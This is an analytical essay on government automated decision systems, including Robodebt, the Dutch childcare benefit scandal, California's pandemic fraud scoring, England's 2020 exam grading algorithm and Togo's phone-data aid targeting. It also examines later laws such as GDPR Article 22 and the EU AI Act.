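Reviewers will repeat mistakes that nobody points out to them. Michigan stopped its automatic decisions in 2015 but did not learn until 2017 how many of its investigators' findings would fail. Each month, a separate team could decide a random sample of cases again, including cases in which nobody complained, without seeing the first outcome. If the team keeps finding the same mistake, as it would have in Michigan with quarterly wages, the agency should suspend the rule that causes it, because reviewing single cases more carefully would not help.

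People can easily underestimate how long this review takes. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each case can handle four an hour, or 150 in a 37.5-hour week. Robodebt sent out about 20,000 letters a week at its height. To review that many cases before sending the letters, the department would have needed about 133 reviewers. That number rises or falls in proportion to the time spent on each case.

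| Minutes per case | Cases per reviewer each week | Reviewers for 20,000 cases a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 450 | About 44 |
| 15 | 150 | About 133 |
| 60 | 37.5 | About 533 |
| 120 | 18.75 | About 1,067 |

These figures allow no time for leave, training or meetings. If reviewers spend 80 per cent of their hours on cases, 167 are needed instead of 133. Fifteen minutes is also optimistic for a case that requires telephoning a claimant and getting payroll records from a former employer, so the lower rows are probably closer to what properly checking a Robodebt case would have taken.

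With only 100 reviewers spending 15 minutes on each case, the department would have fallen behind by 5,000 cases a week, or 65,000 in three months. To avoid a backlog with 20 reviewers, it would have had to limit each review to two and a quarter minutes, hardly enough time to open the file and read the machine's result. The department could instead have sent only as many letters as its staff could review, which would have been 3,000 a week for 20 reviewers at 15 minutes a case.

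## Automated decisions in the pandemic: California, England and Togo

In 2020 many governments turned to software during an emergency, unlike the Australian department and the Dutch benefits office. California had to pay millions of newly unemployed people while criminals filed false claims, England had to grade students whose exams it had cancelled, and Togo wanted to send cash to poor people but did not know who they were.

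### California's suspended claims

In normal times, about 40,000 Californians a week claim unemployment benefit. In the first two months of the pandemic, an average of 500,000 a week did, according to *The 2022-23 Budget* (2022), a paper from the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state's legislature. The Employment Development Department, which pays the benefit, passed about 40 per cent of applications to its staff for further checks. Staff could process about 2,000 claims a day at the start of the pandemic, but from May to July 2020 they received an average of 24,000 a day. By September the backlog was 1.7 million claims.

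A team appointed by the governor found that these checks uncovered only one fraudulent claim for every 500 that staff flagged for closer review. Most of the fraud was in a temporary federal programme for self-employed people, who had no employer to confirm their claims. Claimants could backdate claims to the start of the pandemic, so one false claim might pay out several thousand dollars at once. The state later estimated that fraud in this programme may have reached $18.7 billion.

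By the autumn the department had stopped backdating claims automatically and started making applicants prove their identity through ID.me, a private service that compares a photo or video of the applicant with their documents. Both measures seem to have worked. To check claims it had accepted before these changes, the department hired Pondera, a firm owned by Thomson Reuters, in December to score nearly 10 million of them for signs of fraud. The department then stopped payments on 1.1 million claims without warning. Many people lost access to their accounts on New Year's Eve, as ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts* reported. The department would close their accounts permanently unless they verified their identity through ID.me.

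The higher figure of 1.4 million, which the Legislative Analyst's Office (2021) also used at first, is the number of claims the department suspended. The department told 1.1 million people to verify their identity, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*.

At least 600,000 of the 1.1 million claims, or about 55 per cent, proved legitimate. The rest were not necessarily fraudulent. In the state's regular programme, the department also counted people as suspected fraudsters if they did not confirm their identity. The Legislative Analyst's Office objected that some of them had run out of benefits and had no reason to reply, while others had given up. People whose claims were suspended could have failed to reply for the same reasons. By 18 February 2021, seven weeks after the suspension, about 454,000 people had never opened the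 email telling them to verify their identity.

Legitimate claimants went several weeks without payment. Laurel Carter of Berkeley told LAist that she had received nothing for six weeks and had borrowed from family and friends. About 409,000 people had verified their identity by 18 February, so roughly 190,000 of the 600,000 legitimate claims were still unconfirmed.

The scores may have detected fraud better than the staff had, although the comparison is unfair to the staff because the firm examined claims from a programme full of fraud. The greater mistake was to stop payments because of a score. The Legislative Analyst's Office argued in *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) that the department could have given people 30 days to prove their identity before cutting them off. A few more payments would have gone to criminals, but hundreds of thousands of honest claimants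 could have kept their income.

In January 2021 the California State Auditor (2021) reported that the department did not measure whether its fraud tools worked, so it might be delaying legitimate payments for no benefit. In a reply the auditor published, the department agreed with the auditor's recommendation but defended the new measures as a response to "unprecedented attacks". The legislature's analysts questioned the mass suspension the same month. The department extended the deadline for verification, but claimants still had to get their payments restored one by one.

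The department also did not give the legislature a full account of whom it was turning away. It reported denying 705,000 claims up to June 2021, but left out 3.4 million that it had disqualified under a single procedural rule in the same period. It said it had understood the legislature's question to exclude procedural denials. Most of those disqualifications happened because people had not sent identity documents in time or staff had not processed them. Each field office had an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail. About 200,000 people appealed, and 78 per cent of them won. More eligible people may therefore have lost benefits because of ordinary paperwork than because of the fraud scores.

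In December 2021, a year after it hired Pondera, the department froze 345,000 disability insurance claims over suspected fraud, according to Lookout. Early in 2022 the governor proposed to keep paying for the scoring tool, but the Legislative Analyst's Office advised the legislature to reject the proposal.

### England's grading model

On 18 March 2020 the British education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams in England. They included A levels, which students usually take at 18 and universities use to select applicants, and GCSEs, which students usually take at 16. Students still needed grades by August to take up their places. The government gave Ofqual, the exam regulator, the task of ensuring that the results followed a similar pattern to those of other years.

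Ofqual asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would most likely have achieved and to rank the students in each subject. The teachers' grades were generous. If Ofqual had used them unchanged, the share of A level entries with the top grade, A*, would have risen from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent, according to Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020). Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, which would have been unfair to students with cautious teachers.

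Ofqual therefore used a statistical model to decide how many of each grade a school should receive, and the teachers' ranking to decide which students got them. Teachers' predicted grades affected the results only in small groups. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out the calculation, which an invented A level class of 20 can illustrate.

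The model starts from the school's results in the subject over the previous three years. Suppose half of those students got a B or better. The model then uses GCSE results to check whether this year's class is stronger. National data show how often students with particular GCSE results get each A level grade. Suppose these data predict a B or better for 46 per cent of the school's earlier students and 56 per cent of this year's class, a difference of 10 percentage points.

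Some students have no usable GCSE record, so the model reduces the adjustment in proportion. It takes the share of students with a record in the earlier groups and in the present class, and uses the lower of the two. If that is 80 per cent, it adds 8 points instead of 10. In symbols, the predicted share for each grade is

P = c + r(q − p),

where c is the school's past share, p and q are the shares predicted from GCSE results for the earlier students and the present class, and r is the proportion with a record. Here P = 50 + 0.8 × (56 − 46) = 58 per cent. That is 11.6 students out of 20, so the first 12 in the teacher's ranking get a B or better. The table applies the same calculation to every grade and adds an invented set of teacher's grades for comparison.

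| Grade or better | Past share | Adjustment | Predicted share | Students, by the model | Students, by the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 5% | 0 | 5% | 1 | 2 |
| A | 20% | +4 | 24% | 5 | 7 |
| B | 50% | +8 | 58% | 12 | 15 |
| C | 80% | +4 | 84% | 17 | 19 |
| D | 95% | 0 | 95% | 19 | 20 |
| E | 100% | 0 | 100% | 20 | 20 |

Nine of the 20 students end up one grade below their teacher's prediction. The lowest-ranked student gets an E because one in 20 earlier students did, although her teacher predicted a D. Finally, exam boards turned each student's position into a notional mark and set national grade boundaries. This could move students near a boundary up or down to make the national results match the prediction for the subject.

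The method disadvantaged unusual students most. If a school had had no A* grades in three years, even a brilliant student could get one only if her class had stronger GCSE results than earlier classes or the national step moved her up. After a public consultation, Ofqual (2020) explained that the model would also not account for a school's recent improvement, because it saw a risk of unfairness in doing so.

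Ofqual treated small groups differently because past results are a poor guide to how a handful of students will do. It measured group size by the harmonic mean of the number of current students and the number of past students, an average that gives more weight to the smaller number. A class of 8 in a school with 24 past students counted as 12. If the average was below 15, the model gave some weight to the teacher's grades, and for the smallest groups it used only those grades. Because teachers' grades were generous, students in small classes had an advantage.

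Ofqual had tested the model on 2019 data. Among schools with at least 10 entries in a subject, the model came within one grade of the real result for more than 90 per cent of students in 51 of 55 A level subjects. But a single grade can decide a university place. The tests also relied on schools having ranked their students correctly, which nobody could check without an exam.

In the consultation, 89 per cent of respondents agreed with the model's aims. But in its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020), Ofqual told schools that it would publish the precise details only on results day, which was too late for outsiders to test them. In *Looking ahead to A level results* (2020), published three days before the results, Ofqual objected to the word "downgraded" because a teacher's grade had never been a student's actual result.

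Students learned their grades on 13 August. The process had lowered 39.1 per cent of the teachers' grades and raised 2.26 per cent, according to Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020). Most reductions were by one grade. About 3.3 per cent of the teachers' grades fell by two grades and 0.2 per cent by three or more, Research Professional News (2020) reported.

On 17 August, four days after the results, the government and Ofqual gave every A level student in England the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher. They applied the same rule to GCSEs before those results came out. Scotland had abandoned its calculated grades on 11 August, and Wales did so shortly before England, according to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*.

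Williamson and Roger Taylor, the chair of Ofqual, both apologised but explained the failure differently. In *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, the government blamed anomalies that Ofqual had not anticipated. In *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, Taylor (2020) recalled that Williamson had asked for grades broadly in line with earlier years. Any model that met this request would have had to lower a large number of generous grades, so both men could have expected many disappointed students.

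The reversal also caused problems. It restored the differences between generous and cautious schools that Ofqual had tried to remove. More students now met the conditions of their university offers, so the government had to lift its limits on student numbers and ask universities to find extra places.

### Togo's cash payments

Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, imposed a lockdown soon after its first Covid-19 cases in March 2020. More than half the population lives below the international poverty line, and many people could no longer work. On 8 April the government launched Novissi, a programme that sent cash to people's mobile phones.

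*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how Togo chose who received pandemic aid. The country had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, had no information on wealth. But it had a voter register, updated in late 2019, with the home area and occupation of 3.6 million adults. The first phase paid informal workers, such as street vendors, hairdressers and taxi drivers, in and around the capital, Lomé. Women received $22.50 a month and men $20, for three months. The government did not need machine learning to choose the recipients, who numbered about 510,000.

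The government and the charity GiveDirectly next wanted to reach poor people in the countryside. The money would cover about 29 per cent of those who registered in the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative districts. Aiken and colleagues first identified these cantons from wealth estimates that an algorithm had derived from satellite images. They then used a September 2020 phone survey of 8,915 people to train a model to estimate poverty from phone records, which showed when and where people made calls, how much mobile data they used and how they moved money by phone. The model gave every subscriber in Togo a score, and the programme paid the applicants in those cantons whom the model ranked as poorest.

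To test the method, the researchers simulated several ways of choosing 29 per cent of the surveyed people and measured each one's exclusion error, the share of the poorest 29 per cent that it missed.

| Way of choosing recipients | Exclusion error |
|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% |
| Occupation, starting with the poorest (farm workers) | 59% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% |
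| Poorest cantons | 67% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% |
| Random choice | 70% |
| Informal workers, as in the first phase | 78% |

The model would reach 47 of every 100 people who most needed the money. Paying everyone in the poorest prefectures would reach 39, and the rule from the first phase would reach 22, fewer than a lottery. Half the money paid out under the model would go to people outside the poorest 29 per cent, but this error was fairly mild because about three-quarters of those surveyed were living on less than $1.90 a day.

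The researchers also asked whether it would be better to give everyone an equal share. They assumed that extra money matters more to poorer people, with a small payment worth about eight times as much to someone living on $1 a day as to someone living on $2. Dividing $4 million equally among the 154,238 registered people would give each about $26. Choosing recipients by phone records produced a greater total benefit than equal shares, and in the rural programme it also did better than the other methods available.

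A register of households would have been more accurate than the phone method. In a simulated nationwide programme, the phone method missed 50 per cent of the poorest people, while methods based on detailed household data missed between 37 and 46 per cent. But Togo did not plan to create such a register until 2022, whereas the phone method was ready for the rural programme in November 2020, within about two months of the survey.

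Choosing recipients by their phone records was no faster than paying everyone in a poor district, which needed no survey and which the government had tried in one canton that summer. So the realistic choice in 2020 was between phone records, which would reach 47 of the 100 poorest people, and districts, which would reach about 39. The improvement was modest, and it depended on recent data. When the researchers used phone records and survey answers that were about 18 months old, they lost nearly all of it.

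The exclusion error covers only people with phones. In the 2018–19 survey, half of rural adults owned one (71 per cent of men but only 33 per cent of women). The researchers found that the model did not disadvantage women among the people it could score, but this finding does not cover women without phones. A better model would not have removed the gap in phone ownership or the obstacles to registration. Only about 40 per cent of eligible people tried to register, and 28 per cent of those who tried never succeeded. Those who succeeded needed four attempts on average.

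The researchers who tested the method had also designed it, though they reported its errors in detail. The survey estimated people's poverty from their possessions and household circumstances, because asking about everything they consumed would have taken too long by phone. That estimate explains only about half of the differences in what people consume. The people interviewed had agreed to the use of their phone records, but the model also scored millions of others, whether or not they had applied for help.

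### Why England reversed in four days

The Australian government stopped Robodebt almost three years after the charities' letter of December 2016. England took four days to stop using its A level grading algorithm, largely because every student received the result on the same morning and schools could see by that afternoon what had happened to whole classes. Robodebt letters went out over several years to people who did not know each other, and each could easily believe that the mistake was their own.

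Teachers had also predicted a grade for every student, so a student who received a C could point to a teacher's prediction of a B. To show that a robodebt was wrong, people first had to find their old payslips.

Public sympathy probably mattered too. Students were not to blame for exams that the government had cancelled, and their parents and teachers were ready to speak up for them, whereas Australian ministers had presented people with welfare debts as possible cheats. The English government also had to hurry because universities were about to fill their places, and it could act quickly because exam boards already held the teachers' grades and could reissue results without examining individual cases. In Australia, ending averaging meant giving up savings that the government had already budgeted for.

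California's case tests part of this explanation. The state's department also acted against a huge number of people at once, and the press and official analysts criticised it within weeks, but it did not restore all the payments together. The difference may be that some of the suspended claims were fraudulent. England could raise every disputed grade at little risk, but if California had resumed every payment, it would have paid criminals too. That explains why the department wanted proof of identity, but not why it stopped paying before asking for it.

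| Case | Decisions took effect | What happened to the errors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, A levels | 13 August 2020 | Government replaced all lowered grades at once | 4 days |
| California | Around 31 December 2020 | Claimants proved their identity one by one | Several weeks, more than seven for some |
| Togo, rural phase | From November 2020 | Researchers published estimates of the error rate | About 16 months |

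The Togolese figure measures the time taken to publish the errors, not to correct them. The study could help a later programme choose recipients more accurately, but it came too late for anyone who had needed cash in 2020. A person the model had missed also had less information about the decision than an English student or a Californian claimant. Her score combined hundreds of details of phone use, so she could hardly have worked out why her neighbour received money and she did not.

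The software in Togo and California made mistakes at a similar rate. In the Togolese simulation, 53 per cent of the people selected were not among the poorest 29 per cent, and in California at least 55 per cent of the claims flagged as suspicious were legitimate. Some of the money in Togo went to slightly less poor people, while hundreds of thousands of unemployed people in California lost the income they were living on.

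## Laws and rules written since the two affairs

Robodebt and the Dutch risk model both broke laws already in force. The Social Security Act ruled out averaging, and the Dutch data protection authority found that the use of nationality violated privacy rules. The courts, however, approved the all-or-nothing rule for years. New legislation is therefore useful mainly if it exposes a breach sooner or gives someone the power to stop it. Most of the rules that governments have adopted or proposed since then are meant to expose breaches sooner.

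### What Australia promised after Robodebt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme considered "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm Robodebt did, in a passage quoted by IDM. Two of its recommendations concern automation directly. In recommendation 17.1, the commission asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automated services. It said that people should have a clear path to review, and that departments should explain on their websites, in plain language, that they use automation and how it works. It also said that independent experts should be able to examine the algorithms and the business rules, which are the instructions a program follows, such as "divide the annual income by 26". In recommendation 17.2, the commission asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including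 their technical quality and fairness.

In November 2023, the Australian government accepted the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations on a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them, while it accepted some others only "in principle". This committed it to little, because the commission had only asked it to "consider" the two measures, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet replied that the government would do so. The government rejected the commission's closing proposal to end the blanket secrecy of cabinet documents, which it counted as an observation rather than a recommendation. That secrecy had prevented outside lawyers from seeing the misleading 2015 proposal for Robodebt.

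Public consultation on the legal framework closed in January 2025. A year later the Attorney-General's Department was still developing it, according to iTnews' *OAIC calls on federal agencies to be transparent on ADM use*. In July 2026 the government announced five priorities for AI safety, one of which was for the Attorney-General to lead the development of a framework. *Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reported that the government had not yet decided which systems the rules would cover, whether they would bind contractors, how people could appeal or who would supervise agencies.

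The Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research body, warned on 5 November 2026 that the government risked repeating Robodebt. Its report, *Computer Says No* (unrelated to the 2021 work of the same name on reviewers' accountability), makes eight recommendations, including compulsory audits, a public list of automated systems and an independent body with powers to investigate. By then the government had not given a date for a draft of its own framework, according to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report.

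After the anti-corruption commission's findings in March 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, argued in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) that a culture of compliance had replaced one of integrity, and that only binding rules would prevent a repeat. In September she introduced her own bill, which would require agencies to tell people when a decision was automated, explain the grounds for it and guarantee a right to review. The House of Representatives was still considering the bill in November.

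### Would these measures have stopped Robodebt?

A right to review would have changed little, because recipients already had one. When they won at the tribunal, the department kept averaging other people's incomes. A plain explanation would have helped more, since someone who read that the department had divided their yearly income by 26 could have seen why the debt was wrong. But the charities' umbrella body gave the minister such an explanation within about three months of the full launch, and the scheme continued. Unless the department had published the rule before the launch, publishing it could have brought that warning forward by a few months at most.

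An auditor could have compared a random sample of debts with payslips and calculated the error rate, which the department never did. That rate would have been hard to dismiss as a few unlucky cases. But the commission did not propose giving the auditing body the power to suspend a scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could already investigate in 2017, and officials misled him.

Some of the commission's other recommendations address more directly how earlier warnings were lost. It recommended that officials tell senior staff about tribunal rulings that raise important legal questions, that the tribunal's successor publish such rulings even at the first level, and that department heads and their staff have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. Under these rules, other recipients could have cited Terry Carney's ruling of March 2017, and the officials who withheld information from the Ombudsman would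 have broken a specific duty. But a department could still have applied each ruling only to the case it decided.

Australian agencies also have a poor record of meeting their existing disclosure duties. The Freedom of Information Act requires them to publish the rules and procedures they use for decisions about the public, as Mondaq's *Automated decision‑making and public reporting* explains. The duty dates from 2011, so it applied throughout Robodebt. In October 2025 the Information Commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies legally allowed to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. Nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published guidelines on its use.

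One agency in the review said that it did not use AI without human oversight, although its online portal calculated fees automatically. Both can be true, because a fee calculator need not be AI, but the statement would not help someone who was charged the wrong fee.

A change in the law also has no effect if nobody changes the software. Commonwealth Ombudsman Iain Anderson found in August 2025 that 964 job seekers had unlawfully lost their income support between April 2022 and July 2024, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). His report, described in Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income Support Payments Under Target Compliance Framework*, is subtitled *When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't*. The advocacy group Economic Justice Australia says about 310,000 people were affected from 2020 to 2024.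 The longer period alone can't explain such a large gap, so the two counts probably reflect different views of what was unlawful. Even on the lower count, the cancellations continued through the royal commission's hearings and for a year after it reported.

A legal framework can also fail if parliament authorises the bad rule. The journalist and academic Eltham, in *Robodebt was both a crime and a preventable disaster*, argues that Robodebt would probably have been legal, and might still be running, if the government had been able to amend the Social Security Act in 2015. He is right that legality does not guarantee fairness. But the amendment would have had to pass a Senate the government did not control, and senators could have asked how averaging worked before the first letter went out.

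### The aged care tool

In February 2026 the independent member of parliament Monique Ryan asked whether the government's new system for older people was "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). An assessor interviews older Australians who want publicly funded help at home and enters information about their health and daily life into the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm uses these entries to set the level of funding, and another sets the person's priority, which determines how long they wait.

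Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* reports that the tool combines 11 validated measures and that their error rates compound. If each measure were right 95 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, the chance that all 11 were right would be 0.95 to the power of 11, or about 57 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, because in practice some errors occur together and a small error in one measure may leave the funding level unchanged.

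The main complaint is that assessors are not allowed to correct the result. HelloCare (2025) reported that a guide the department issued in May 2025 had let them accept or adjust it, and that the software had buttons for doing so. On 14 October, weeks before the tool became compulsory, a health official emailed a colleague a list of agreed points on override, marked as highly important (Department of Health and Aged Care, *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool*, 2026, released under freedom of information law). Since November 2025 assessors have had no legal power to replace the result.

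Some people who asked for a new assessment because their health had worsened received a lower level of support, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one family's complaint that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. It rightly notes that one complaint does not show how often the tool goes wrong.

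The assessor has evidence from a conversation with the person concerned, which the Michigan reviewers often lacked, but the government has taken away her power to change the decision. Under Robodebt, by contrast, the government removed the official from the decision.

The department at first blamed inappropriate results on what assessors had entered, and The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* ridiculed that reply. The department's more serious argument is that a standard method can share out limited aged care money more consistently than thousands of assessors with their own ideas of need. If assessors could freely raise the level of support, people with a generous assessor might get help at the expense of others who needed it more.

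Anderson published a highly critical report on 26 October 2026. He found the department's administration of the system unreasonable and said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department disclosed more about it. He did not test whether the results were clinically correct, so there is still no error rate. The department cited 22,000 trials in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. Anderson objected that its trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He also found that the department had not complied with recommendations 17.1 and 17.2, although only the government as a whole could carry out large parts of them.

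The ombudsman wrote that the department had failed to understand important parts of its own legal rules and might still not understand them, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. This recalls the Robodebt compliance branch. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reported that the department had also failed to check whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. That finding also weakens the case for letting assessors override the algorithm, because an unqualified assessor could make results worse.

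Anderson recommended changing the law to let officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, though it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce the algorithm's results. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027 and has promised an independent review of the algorithms in the first half of that year.

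Opposition, Green and independent senators had already passed a bill requiring the tool to support assessors' professional judgement, not replace it, but the lower house had not passed it by July. In late November a Senate committee also called for an immediate change in the law, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. By then the tool had been compulsory for a year, and assessors still could not overrule it.

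The comparison with Robodebt is partly encouraging. In 2017 the Ombudsman accepted the departments' account, but in 2026 the Ombudsman tested the department's claims about its trials and rejected them. The government also responded with reviews instead of attacking the people who complained. But the aged care rules are part of the law, so a court finding that the tool follows them would not end the practice, and the Ombudsman can only recommend a change.

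### The Dutch register and Article 22

The Dutch government opened a public algorithm register in December 2022. Public bodies use it to describe their algorithms, including each algorithm's purpose, the data it uses and the role officials play. Registration was not legally required when the register opened, and each body writes its own entries.

An accurate register entry on the childcare risk model would have shown that citizenship raised some parents' scores. Lawyers could then have challenged this years before the data protection authority reported in 2020. But in 2017 the tax authority wrongly told that regulator that it did not select parents by nationality, and it might well have put the same wrong information in a register. An entry would also not have helped with the all-or-nothing rule, which was already public in court rulings.

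European data protection law has a stronger rule in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for explicit consent, contracts and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Human involvement has to be meaningful, so having an official merely approve the computer's result does not satisfy the rule.

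In 2019 The Conversation's *We need human oversight of machine decisions to stop robo-debt drama* concluded that, under Article 22, Robodebt would have needed meaningful human involvement. This seems right for debts that the online system raised when people did not reply. The forecast savings depended on using few staff, so the rule might have made the plan much less attractive in 2015. It would not have covered the manual phase that began that year, when officials applied the same averaging themselves. A government could also have looked for an exception. Dutch law, for example, allows automated decisions that an authority needs for a public task, provided they do not involve profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics or circumstances. It is debatable whether spreading a known income over 26 fortnights would count as profiling.

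The Dutch risk model, by contrast, certainly profiled parents, but an official decided each case afterwards. For 18 months after Article 22 took effect, the benefits office used the model to select applications, and none of the three violations that the regulator found in 2020 concerned that article.

A later judgment would have given parents a better argument. SCHUFA, a German company, scores how likely people are to pay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA maintained that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding on a contract with the person. Otherwise people could be left without an explanation, because the scoring company would not count as the decision-maker and the lender cannot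 explain how the score was calculated.

In the Dutch case, officials did not see the score and decided each file on other grounds, so the final decision did not draw strongly on it. But the score largely determined who was checked, and new applicants received no money during the check. A parent could therefore argue that the selection already affected her significantly. If that argument had succeeded, the benefits office could have complied by putting officials in charge of the selection or finding a legal basis for automating it, but neither change would have reduced what a parent owed for a missing receipt.

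### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats systems as high-risk if they are used to decide whether people are entitled to public benefits or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. This classification places duties on both the company that supplies the system and the authority that uses it. A system in this field that profiles people is high-risk even if it performs only a minor task. The last column of the table applies three of the duties to the childcare risk model.

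| Duty | What it requires | Likely effect on the Dutch benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Competent staff with the authority to disregard or reverse a result, who are aware of automation bias | Small, because officials already decided each case themselves |
| Impact assessment (Article 27) | Before first use, a public body describes who will be affected, the risks to them and the planned oversight, and sends the results to a supervisory authority | Possibly large, because the office did not properly examine whom the model selected until late 2019 |
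| Explanation (Article 86) | On request, the authority explains the system's role in a harmful decision and the decision's main elements | Useful to parents who had no idea why they had lost their benefit after a check |

The impact assessment is the most promising of the three because it comes before the first decision. The office would have had to consider in 2013 how the citizenship indicator might affect foreign parents. But the office would have written the assessment itself, and Article 27 does not require the supervisory authority to approve the system before it is used. The deputy ombudsman accepted the office's explanation of the indicator in 2013, and a supervisor might have accepted a written assessment too.

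The Dutch risk model had probably not selected most of the recognised victims, so none of these duties would have covered their cases. The Act would very likely not have covered Robodebt either, because its definition of AI includes only systems that infer how to produce their output, not software that only carries out rules written by people. The Australian aged care tool would probably fall outside the Act too, since the department describes it as rule-based and says it is not AI. Yet Robodebt and the aged care tool each affected far more people than the Dutch risk model did.

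The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for fields such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Public authorities have longer for systems they already use, until 2 August 2030 according to AI Equilibrium, a guide written before the postponement. An existing model like the Dutch one could therefore run for years before the authority had to assess its effects.

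Article 46 of the Act also allows exceptions in emergencies. Normally the supplier must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, before anyone uses a high-risk system. A supervisory authority can temporarily allow use before this check is complete for exceptional reasons, including public security and the protection of people's life and health. In urgent cases involving public security or an imminent threat to life, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system without permission, as long as they apply for permission without undue delay. If the supervisory authority refuses, they must stop using the system at once and discard the results.

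The supervisor can grant permission under the derogation only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's technical requirements, including those on human oversight. Suppliers of benefit systems normally carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so the derogation would save less time than if an outside inspector were involved. The systems in the two affairs could not have qualified, because officials in both countries acted to save money and prevent fraud, with no threat to anyone's life.

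### The case for looser rules

Rules like these can also delay help. In 2020 California's manual checks left a backlog of 1.7 million claims and uncovered very little fraud. A law requiring a person to examine every benefit decision would make such backlogs more likely. Agencies may also avoid useful automation because they fear the paperwork or a lawsuit.

The British government made a similar argument for its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which relaxed the Article 22 rules the United Kingdom had kept after leaving the European Union. Under the act, organisations may generally make significant decisions by machine alone if they inform the person, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, such as health information. In December 2024, Maggie Jones, a junior technology minister, defended the plan as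 a way to support economic growth, productivity and better services while protecting the public. She also said human involvement would have to be meaningful to count, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords debate government approach to automated decision-making*.

Tim Clement-Jones, a member of the House of Lords, replied that the protections were too weak. He cited the 2020 exam grades and councils' use of fraud scores on 540,000 people, and proposed compulsory impact assessments for public bodies. The government considered its bill and its transparency standard sufficient. He objected that public bodies had published only six records under that standard since 2022. The total later reached only 23.

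Bills in Australia and New Zealand would let governments automate more decisions. The Australian bill, on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercises of discretion. Former human rights commissioner Ed Santow warned that such decisions would become harder to review, according to iTnews. The Green Party, which opposes the New Zealand bill of May 2026, says in *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival* (2026) that the bill would allow any decision on social security benefits to be automated, and cites Robodebt as a warning.

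The argument about speed is strongest against requiring an official to examine every case. It is much weaker against publishing a rule or testing a sample of decisions, which take some staff time but need not delay anyone's payment. It also does not justify the ban on overrides in Australian aged care, because the assessor has already interviewed the applicant and could usually correct an obviously wrong result with little extra time.

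The British safeguards also depend on people objecting after the decision. Many Robodebt recipients never saw the first letter. A right to ask for a human would have helped some of the people who phoned Centrelink, but not someone who first learned of the debt from a collection agency.

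## What the cases imply for using AI in a crisis

The six systems described so far had different purposes, but each let a government make decisions about far more people than its staff could have in the same time. Three of the six were used in an emergency.

| Case | Task automated | Source of the error | Time to stop | Reversibility | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Calculating and collecting debts | Yearly income spread over fortnights | 2 years 11 months from the charities' letter | Debts cancelled as a group; other harm assessed person by person | Corruption findings against two officials, no prosecution |
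| Dutch childcare benefit | Choosing some of the parents to check | All-or-nothing rule, applied by officials | 7 years from the tax chief's warning in 2012 | Family by family, still unfinished | The cabinet resigned |
| Michigan | Finding benefit fraud | Averaged wages; silence taken as dishonesty | 4 months after claimants sued | Findings re-examined one by one over two years | The state paid a settlement; two supervisors had immunity |
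| California | Scoring claims for fraud | Payments stopped before claimants could prove their identity | No general stop | Payments restored one by one | Auditor and analysts criticised the department |
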